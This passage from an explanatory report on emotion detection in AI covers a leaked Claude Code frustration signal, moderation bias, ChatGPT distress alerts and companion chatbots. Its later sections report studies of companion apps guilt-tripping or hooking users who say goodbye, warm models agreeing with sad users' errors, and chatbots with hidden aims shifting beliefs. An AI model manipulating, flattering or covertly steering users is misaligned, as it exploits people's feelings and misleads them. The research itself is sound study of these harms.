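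The developer Alex Kim published an analysis, *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), on the day the code spread. He later told Scientific American that the frustration signal does not change the model's replies and is "just a product health metric" that shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Kim joked about a language model company using such an old technique, but thought it practical because running a language model on every message would be expensive.

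Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment. But Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed the purpose in a public reply to Chowdhury, which Tangermann quotes in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*. Cherny said the signal is one of those Anthropic uses "to figure out if people are having a good experience" and that the results go on a dashboard. This supports Kim's reading, although Cherny did not say in the reply whether Anthropic also keeps the signal with individual users' accounts.

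The patterns are a poor measure of one person's mood. A Slashdot reader pointed out that "wtf! It is working!" would count as negative. The patterns match "This is so frustrating" but not "This is really frustrating", and they match no part of the message about the third faulty replacement. They would also miss most complaints in other languages, because all the phrases are English.

Those errors matter less for comparing releases. If half the matches are false alarms both before and after an update, a rise in matches from 2% to 3% of messages still suggests that something went wrong. The comparison fails if the users change too, because people differ in how readily they swear. *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* (Caswell, 2026) cites research finding that one in three Americans swear at AI chatbots. An influx of people who swear freely could raise the match rate even if the product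 had improved.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Scientific American that how companies use such a signal is a separate question from how simple it is, because they can repurpose it (a risk discussed in the section on privacy).

A wrong judgement about hostility can now have consequences for Claude's users. Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, but still allows ordinary frustration and criticism. The rule took effect on 12 November. The main penalty is that Claude ends the conversation, according to *Calling Claude a clanker probably won't cost you your account* (Wojcik, 2026). The leaked patterns would be a bad way to enforce this rule, because they would flag a programmer who swears once at a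 failed test and miss sustained cruelty in polite language.

### Scoring employees' messages

Chowdhury also found a fuller mood classifier in the leaked code that monitored only Anthropic's employees. When it classified an employee as frustrated, it prompted them to share their session transcript, much like a request for a bug report. The prompt gives employees some control over the transcript, but the software has already classified their mood by then.

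An employer could run similar software on workplace chat to track morale. "This sucks" in a team channel might refer to a bug, a new policy or a manager, and the label would be the same. Staff who know about the monitoring may also write more cheerfully than they feel. Yu and colleagues extended their model to employees who behave strategically under monitoring, and found that errors in the software can sometimes make it more profitable for the employer. (The section on the law covers the EU's rule on emotion recognition at work.)

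Support agents are especially exposed to monitoring because nearly everything they do leaves a transcript. Wang and colleagues used a language model to score how much empathy Taobao's workers showed after taking over a chat. The model agreed well with two trained assistants who labelled 500 chats (kappa above 0.8) on a related set of scores that included empathy. This was a research measure, but a manager could easily adopt it.

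Workers scored about 1.7 out of 3 for empathy whether the transfer followed frustration or a request the chatbot could not handle, but customers' ratings fell sharply only in the first case. The workers' scores for taking the initiative and offering solutions did differ between the two cases, so a manager who monitored only for a caring tone would have missed the lack of practical help.

The customer's mood is also an unfair measure of the agent, because a chatbot may have angered the customer before the agent took over. Taobao normally multiplied workers' pay per chat by a quality bonus, but it paid only by volume for the types of chat its chatbot could handle. This protected workers from losing pay over the chatbot's mistakes, but gave them no direct financial reason to spend longer helping an angry customer. A company that still wants to judge agents by customers' tone could at least compare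 the customer's messages just after the transfer with those at the end, so that it doesn't blame the agent for earlier anger.

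## Moderation and the detection of distress

Platforms and general-purpose chatbots also infer emotions to protect people. A social network may use signs of hostility to decide which comments to remove, and a chatbot may look for signs that a user is suicidal. Mistakes can do more harm here than in most customer service, because the software may silence someone who has done nothing wrong or miss someone whose life is in danger.

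### Disapproval, anger and abuse

Large platforms receive too many comments for people to read them all, so software scores them first. A platform might remove comments that score above 0.95 for toxicity, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a moderator, and publish the rest. Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, predicts how readers will react to a comment. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

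An anger score measures how angry a message sounds, which is different from how harmful it is. Suppose the shop with the faulty replacements runs a public forum. One customer writes, "Fourteen days is too short for returns," which expresses disapproval. Another writes, "I'm bloody furious, this is the third broken one," which expresses anger about a product. A third person writes, "We should find out where the support staff live," which is a threat but contains no insult, swear word or emotion word. A filter that relied on anger would probably flag the furious customer and miss the threat.

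Whether a comment is abusive depends on what it does to its target, and a calm person can write an abusive one. Emotion labels blur the difference between abuse and anger. As mentioned earlier, these labels may group disapproval with anger, and several language models overuse the disapproval label. A platform that removed comments based on such labels could delete much ordinary disagreement. Li and colleagues list moderation among the high-stakes uses of emotion recognition, in which misreading people can do social harm.

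### Criticism, reclaimed slurs and dialect

Toxicity classifiers also make mistakes with words that usually signal abuse. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), a set of 29 tests for hate speech detectors, includes short sentences that quote hateful remarks in order to condemn them. The detectors tested often flagged these as hateful. A filter with this fault can remove a complaint about racism for quoting the racist remark.

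Reclaimed slurs cause a similar problem. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Kezar and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built from 109 templates that use LGBTQ+ slurs in non-derogatory ways. Gender-queer annotators judged whether each text was harmful, given who had written it. The five language models did worst when a text showed signs that its writer belonged to the group the slur targets, with F1 scores of 0.24 or less. The templates deliberately focus on hard cases, so the scores don't show how often models make this mistake on a real platform.

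The best-known evidence on dialect comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), in which Sap, Card and colleagues studied widely used collections of labelled tweets. Annotators had marked tweets in African American English as toxic more often than other tweets, and classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label them offensive. In a separate experiment, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect. This suggests that part of the problem came from annotators misjudging how the words sounded to the people using them.

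Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern for emotion labels in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*. They used 875 tweets from Los Angeles, and Black annotators fluent in African American English labeled the tweets that used it heavily. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. GPT models' false-alarm rates were also more than twice as high for African American English. The sample is small and comes from one city, but platforms that treat anger as a sign of hostility could make the same error.

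A platform can check for this bias by measuring false alarms separately for each dialect, using labels from people who speak it. Raising the flagging threshold for everyone would reduce false alarms but leave more real abuse online, some of it aimed at the same groups.

### How often ChatGPT users show signs of distress

OpenAI's investigators originally searched ChatGPT conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By late 2025, OpenAI was also estimating how many users showed signs of three kinds of distress or dependence, and it published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

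The last column of the table applies those rates to the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

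Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them twice. For suicide, the two percentages also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that could change materially. (The section on companion chatbots discusses emotional reliance.)

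OpenAI had also updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. On over 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader rated 91% of the new model's replies as meeting OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the previous version. For psychosis and mania, the score rose from 27% to 92%. These improvements are large, but OpenAI designed the tests around its own standard, and clinicians who graded replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Because the scores measure only how well the model replies in difficult conversations, they do not show how many harmless conversations the software flags.

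### What happens after ChatGPT detects a risk

OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT to notice warning signs and also runs separate monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among its monitoring tools.

Emotion words alone are a poor guide to danger. *What ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), an app company's digest of published tests, describes a test in which a user mentioned having just lost a job and asked about tall bridges, and GPT-4o listed some. The question about bridges expresses no emotion and is worrying only when read together with the news about the job.

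Those two pieces of information may also appear in different conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the safety summaries that ChatGPT has used since May 2026. A specially trained model writes these short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT uses them when a later conversation raises a similar concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are not for general personalisation. In OpenAI's tests, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could affect how ChatGPT later responds to the user.

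OpenAI reports that these changes improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

When ChatGPT detects a risk, it may refuse to give dangerous details, try to calm the user down, or suggest a helpline. In September 2025, OpenAI also began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

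Adults can also nominate one person for ChatGPT to alert if they seem to be at risk of suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, set out the process:

1. The user chooses an adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If the monitoring software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
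3. Trained reviewers read the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the situation may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way. It includes no transcript.

The message also warns that the system may have misunderstood the conversation. This is a sensible precaution, but a worried parent or partner may give it little attention.

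Human review takes time, and OpenAI's capacity for it is unclear. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review.

For teenagers, a similar process can alert a parent who has linked their account to the child's. OpenAI contacts the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. However, *Helping people when they need it most*, a 2025 OpenAI post, said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

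### Why rare states produce many false alarms

The precision of a detector depends on its recall, r, the base rate, b, and the false-alarm rate, f. The base rate is the share of users who are in the state the detector is meant to identify. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other users whom it flags.

Out of N users, Nb are in the state, and the detector correctly flags rNb of them. The other N(1 − b) are not in the state, and it wrongly flags fN(1 − b) of them. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N:

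precision = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose 0.15% of users are suicidal, which matches OpenAI's estimate, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The detector's two figures are invented. Out of a million users, it would find 1,350 of the 1,500 who are suicidal and wrongly flag 9,985 others, so about 12% of the flagged users would be suicidal.

| | Suicidal | Not suicidal | Total |
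|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 flags, 1,350 are correct, a precision of about 12%. Most flags are false alarms because users who are not suicidal outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more false alarms than correct flags. At the lower base rate that OpenAI gives for psychosis and mania, the same detector would have a precision of about 6%.

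On a test set in which half the users were suicidal, its precision would be 99%, so precision measured on a research dataset may not carry over to real use. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 studies and found that few had evaluated models in real healthcare settings. Some of the datasets identify people as depressed from posts in which they say so, which leaves out anyone who hides it.

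To reach a precision of 50% with the same recall, the invented detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 740 users who are not suicidal. Developers could raise the threshold to get closer to this, but the detector would then miss more people in danger. OpenAI says that useful recall requires some false positives, but it does not give a false-alarm rate for its own detectors alongside its estimates.

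Human review greatly improves precision. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. They would pass on 1,215 suicidal users and about 499 others, so 71% of the users they passed on would be suicidal. But only 81% of all suicidal users would now be found, because reviewers would dismiss some correct flags. At 900 million users, the hypothetical detector would flag about 10 million people a week. If each review took two minutes, checking every flag would take nearly 10,000 reviewers working 35 hours a week.

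False alarms can also distort the published rates. If OpenAI's 0.15% were simply the share of users flagged by a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the true rate would be about 0.11%. OpenAI notes that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported rates of such rare events.

### Missed alerts and unnecessary ones

*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the Youth AI Safety Institute in October 2026, is the most detailed outside test of ChatGPT's alerts. Testers posing as teenagers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, and receives some of its funding from AI companies.

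The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. In one conversation, a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about self-harm for 15 minutes, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an institute member's account of the same test. The testers received four alerts in all, and only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects.

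OpenAI objected that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the conversations may have ended before then. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, also includes the institute's reply that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert. The delay probably explains some of the missing alerts, but it would also leave a family without alerts if a teenager disclosed a crisis on the first day.

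The pattern of alerts suggests that the system relies heavily on repeated signs, though this is a guess because the testers could not see how it worked. Waiting for repeated signs would reduce false alarms but miss a teenager who says something alarming only once.

After the launch, ChatGPT also named a hotline less often in reply to prompts that the institute's clinical reviewers judged to need a crisis resource (23%, down from 33%). It referred teenagers to a medical or mental health professional less often too (58%, down from 68%), but it more often encouraged them to talk to a trusted adult, which may be more useful to some teenagers than a phone number.

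Chatbots other than ChatGPT also have this problem. Moen's digest reports one study in which none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis, and another in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

False alarms are harder to document. When OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to other models in September 2025, some subscribers complained that ChatGPT switched models whenever they wrote about their feelings. These complaints cannot show how often the switch was unnecessary. People who are given a helpline number they don't need usually have little reason to report it, while a missed crisis may end in a death and a lawsuit. Fowler counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide. The public record therefore probably understates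 false alarms compared with missed crises.

### When false alarms are acceptable

The strongest reason to look for distress is that a person may reveal it only to a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died by suicide. No one can know whether an alert would have saved her, but it would have given her family a chance to help.

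Some people also want software to notice their distress. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes focus groups that Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention organisation, held with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived suicide attempts. Participants liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. They already attended peer support groups, so they may be more willing to accept help than most. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who have never opened up may be reluctant to name anyone, partly because suicidal people often believe they are a burden to others.

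The feature is also easy to miss. A producer who created a ChatGPT account for NPR's story saw no mention of it during setup. When she asked the voice version about it, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR it had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures.

Whether a precision of 12% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. At that precision, there are about 7.4 false alarms for each correct one. A response is worthwhile if the average benefit to one suicidal user is greater than the harm done to 7.4 others. (This leaves out the cost of running the system, and some laws require chatbots to respond to distress whatever the balance, as discussed in the section on the law.)

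A helpline link passes this test easily. It may annoy someone who was writing a crime novel or describing a bad day, but they can ignore it. A more cautious reply carries a little more risk, because it may withhold information that a nurse or a worried friend needs.

A message to a relative is more serious because it could reveal a private struggle to someone who reacts badly. Users who fear this may stop being honest with the chatbot. At a precision of 12%, a company should not send such messages automatically. OpenAI's process reduces the risk by having a person review the conversation and letting the user choose the contact, but a false alarm can still do harm.

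Sending the police requires much stronger evidence, because officers may frighten the person or use force, and the visit may end in a hospital stay the person did not want or need. Planned violence is also probably far rarer than suicidal intent. If one user in 100,000 were planning an attack, the invented detector would be right about fewer than one in 1,000 of the people it flagged. Most of the rest might be people like the furious customer in the shop's forum, who could write "I'll kill whoever packed this" without meaning it. A reviewer would have to look for a target, a plan or a history of threats before calling the police, because anger alone would be almost useless for identifying which of these people was dangerous.

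## Companion chatbots, advertising and manipulation

A companion chatbot is designed for ongoing emotional or social interaction, usually as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika gives each user one companion, while Character.ai offers millions of user-created characters. Most of the companies that run these chatbots earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they tend to earn more when people stay longer. A chatbot that responds well to feelings can comfort a lonely person, but a company can use the same ability to keep that person in the app or sell them something.

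### How an inferred feeling becomes influence

Suppose the customer with the third faulty replacement describes her problem to a shopping assistant that earns commission on what she buys. A system that exploited her feelings could work in five steps:

1. **Detect a state.** The software infers from "I feel stupid for ordering again" that she is embarrassed.
2. **Predict a response.** Past sales suggest that embarrassed customers will pay more to avoid another mistake.
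3. **Choose the reply or offer.** The assistant recommends an expensive model as "the one careful buyers choose".
4. **Measure the result.** The software records whether she buys it.
5. **Repeat.** It updates its prediction and applies it to the next embarrassed customer.

This version depends on accurate recognition. If the software misclassifies "thanks anyway" as gratitude, it will choose an offer meant for a grateful customer, and the sales figures for each emotion will include people who felt something else.

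However, a company can leave out the label. It can train software to predict engagement directly from the conversation and then choose the reply with the highest prediction:

a* = argmaxₐ Q(x, a)

Here x is the conversation so far, a is a possible reply, and Q is the predicted engagement, such as the number of further messages. The formula has no term for emotion. Suppose a companion app tries two replies to people who write late at night that they are going to bed. After "Sleep well", 10% send another message. After "Wait, I wanted to tell you something", 40% do. Software that maximises messages will choose the second reply, and with enough data it may learn that this reply works best on people whose messages have features associated with loneliness. Training for engagement could use the information about emotion that probes have found in language models' activations. The company doesn't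 need to define loneliness or check that the software can recognise it, but it does need to measure the result, which only requires counting messages or sales.

### Comfort, open persuasion and manipulation

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) draws on philosophers' work to define manipulation as "hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in beliefs, desires, or emotions" and steers people away from rational thinking. Persuasion, by contrast, means arguing openly for a position that the other person can judge on its merits.

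A shopping assistant that infers a customer is embarrassed could comfort, persuade or manipulate her. "You did nothing wrong by ordering again" is comfort if its purpose is to make her feel better. "This model costs more but has a longer warranty, and we earn commission on it" is open persuasion, because she can compare the warranties and give the advice less weight because of the commission. "Careful buyers choose this one" is manipulation if the software chose those words to exploit her embarrassment and hid the commission.

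"You did nothing wrong" would also be manipulative if the assistant used it to distract her from asking for a refund. An observer can't identify manipulation from the wording alone and needs to know what the system is trying to achieve, which a transcript may not reveal.

Shen and colleagues distinguish whether influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong. A chatbot that used hidden pressure to get someone to sleep more would be manipulative but might do them good. The harm also depends on how vulnerable the person is, whether they can reverse the decision, and how much power whoever is influencing them has. Influence doesn't need every feature in the definition to count as manipulative, so the definition is better suited to judging how manipulative a reply is than to classifying replies as manipulative or not.

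Nor does manipulation require anyone to have planned it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, point out that it can emerge from training that rewards agreeable answers. A company that rewards long conversations could end up with a clingy chatbot without asking for one. (The section on the law covers bans on manipulative techniques.)

### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

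A user's farewell is a good place to look for manipulation, because the user clearly wants to leave and the company may have a reason to keep them talking. Farewells are also easy to detect. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched data from three chatbots for 60 expressions such as "gtg". Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and farewells were more common in longer conversations.

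The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o posed as the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and sent a farewell chosen at random from a prepared list. The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, had none.

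The most common tactic, in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Another 21% implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 13% used the language of physical restraint. The test used a simulated user, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", so it doesn't measure how often people encounter such replies.

Some of the replies may also be innocent, since "You're leaving already?" is a normal thing for a friend to say. Two of the researchers classified the replies and agreed almost perfectly, but, as with emotion labels, agreement doesn't prove that the category is right. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some of these may be possessive because their creators wrote them that way. The test can't distinguish such characters from a company's effort to retain users. Still, Flourish's 200 replies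 show that a companion chatbot can let people leave without pressuring them to stay.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies (the neutral one was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

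| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time (seconds) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint about getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to be left alone | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

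All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye did. On average, the hint led to nearly 16 times as many messages as the neutral goodbye (the figure in the abstract is up to 14 times), an increase of about three messages and 82 seconds. The ratio is so large mainly because hardly anyone replied to the neutral goodbye.

The hint also invites an answer, since people have to reply to learn what the one more thing is. A fairer comparison would include a friendly, non-manipulative question, such as "What are you doing tonight?" Without one, the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from manipulation and how much from giving people something to respond to.

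Based on participants' ratings of their own feelings, curiosity explained part of the hint's effect. Anger explained part of the increase in messages after every tactic, because some people stayed to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the increase. In a sample of the conversations that continued, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot as they left.

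None of this required inferring how participants felt. The companion sent the same replies whether they were happy, bored or lonely. The hint had about the same effect after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15.

De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually requires some closeness, so pleas might work better on people who have talked to a companion for months than on strangers paid to chat once. But the pleas and the grabbed arm also made people much more likely to say they would quit. The hint did not, so a company that tracked both messages and cancellations would have a reason to keep using it.

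### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Some people also use general-purpose chatbots for company. Two linked studies from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab provide the best evidence on how common this is and whether it harms users, although OpenAI has a stake in the results.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 classifiers, each a question about a conversation that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence on the chatbot. If one of these is positive, the software runs the related ones among 20 narrower classifiers, which check, for example, whether the user seeks support or the chatbot uses a pet name.

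The researchers ran these classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. They looked most closely at transcripts from about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode. Most classifiers rarely or never fired for most of these users. The classifiers fired regularly for the top tenth, and for a small number of people they fired in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI's later estimate, mentioned in the previous section, that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment is consistent with a small but intensely involved group.

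Phang and colleagues checked the classifiers against only a small set of internal examples, and they describe the results as general statistics, not precise descriptions of individual conversations. In a related four-week trial, the software marked a whole conversation if any message triggered a classifier, which inflates the figures for long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages and its errors were independent, it would wrongly mark about 39% of 50-message conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The software classified each of the 3 million platform conversations as a whole, which avoided this problem.

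Among about 400 people who also completed a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. This suggests that the labels reflect real differences between groups of users, though they may still be wrong about any one person.

The classifiers show that a company can carry out the first step of influence, detecting an emotional state, across millions of conversations. OpenAI used them for research here, and nothing in the study suggests that it used them to choose replies that would keep people talking. The researchers did link the labels to internal user identifiers so that they could follow people over time. (The next section discusses what happens when companies store such labels.)

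Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the four-week trial in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the participant liked). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

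On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or other outside events could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

That pattern does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers did not assign people to use the chatbot heavily. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more. The researchers did assign topics at random, which gives better evidence about emotional conversations. At similar levels of use, participants told to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent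 on the chatbot. This gives little support to the idea that talking about feelings makes people dependent.

Companion chatbots may also do some people good. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research, including their own, showing that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. This is consistent with their findings about farewells, since an app can comfort someone for twenty minutes and then pressure them not to leave. A lonely user may reasonably think the comfort is worth the annoyance.

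### Warm models and sad users

A chatbot can also mislead people in distress when it isn't designed to keep them engaged or sell them anything. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether a warmer style makes models less accurate. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, on the rewritten replies.

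The researchers asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

The researchers then added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the original models', compared with 6.8 points higher for the same questions without any personal remark. (The 7.4 above comes from a separate calculation.) Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points, and it was 12.1 points when the user also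 expressed an emotion.

Suppose the customer tells a warm chatbot, "I feel so stupid. I suppose I can't get a refund now that I've accepted two replacements." If she can still get a refund, the chatbot should tell her. A model that has learned to soothe may instead agree that the situation is frustrating and help her accept the loss. She would then lose money, even though nobody intended to mislead her.

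Ibrahim and colleagues tested their explanation in several ways. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model, so fine-tuning had not simply damaged them. Two models fine-tuned on cold versions of the same conversations had error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower than the originals. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, also tended to reduce accuracy, but less consistently.

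This is strong evidence that warmth itself can cause the errors in the tested models. However, all five models date from 2024, and the researchers rewarded warmth without also training for accuracy. A developer could do both, and the study does not show that newer commercial models have the same trade-off. It does show that a model can give sad people worse responses without a separate step that labels them as sad.

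### Changing beliefs with a hidden aim

Shen and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change what people believe, which is different from holding their attention. In the study, 1,035 adults in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on money, health, work, privacy or relationships. For most participants, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden aim, either harmful, such as encouraging dependence on AI, or beneficial. Some versions also received the participant's personal profile. Two control versions had no hidden aim.

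Participants rated a related statement, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes", from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. This average includes the control groups and people who moved away from the chatbot's aim, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. But participants whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

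Existing tools for spotting manipulation barely predicted how much people's beliefs changed. Shen and colleagues tested nine scores from earlier research, and only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with belief change, at 0.14. A reader can ignore an obvious guilt trip but be persuaded by a calm, one-sided answer.

The researchers also had four language models predict each person's final rating from the conversation and their first rating. The predicted and actual changes were moderately correlated (0.38 to 0.46), but even the best model, GPT-4o, missed by an average of 14.3 points. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have missed by 15.7. Adding people's personalities, values and demographic details helped one model a little and the others hardly at all. Predicting how a particular person will respond, the second step of the process described earlier,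 therefore seems hard even with a detailed profile.

The study provides little evidence about matching tactics to moods, because the software chose the chatbot's tactics at random. It also measured beliefs only right after the conversation, so the changes may have faded within hours.

Smith and colleagues tested whether exposing a chatbot's manipulative tactics protects people. Their interface, DISARM, labels each manipulative reply with the type of pressure it applies. Users can click to see the relevant phrase, the tactic, and the hidden aim it may serve. In an experiment, 488 Americans talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, and about half saw these labels after the third reply. Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them.

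The difference of 12 points is large, but the 15.3 figure is probably an overestimate of the chatbot's influence. The researchers offered people topics they had first rated among their lowest, and unusually low ratings tend to rise somewhat when people rate the same topics again. There was also no group with an honest chatbot. Neither problem explains the difference between the two groups, because both groups were subject to them equally. But DISARM also told participants that the chatbot could be manipulative, and the researchers did not test whether a one-line warning would have worked as well.

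A larger obstacle is that DISARM could identify the tactics only because the chatbot recorded its plan before each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11). A company trying to manipulate its users would be unlikely to share the plan. The labels could still help an honest company check its own chatbot, or support a rule requiring disclosure of commercial aims.

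Even with the labels, participants offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages, and they questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Many protected their beliefs by arguing with the advice or asking for alternatives.

### Advertising and mood

The idea of selling advertisements based on inferred moods is older than modern chatbots. In May 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document prepared for an advertiser. The document described how Facebook could tell from the posts and activity of young people, some still at school, when they felt "stressed", "anxious", "stupid" or "useless", among other things.

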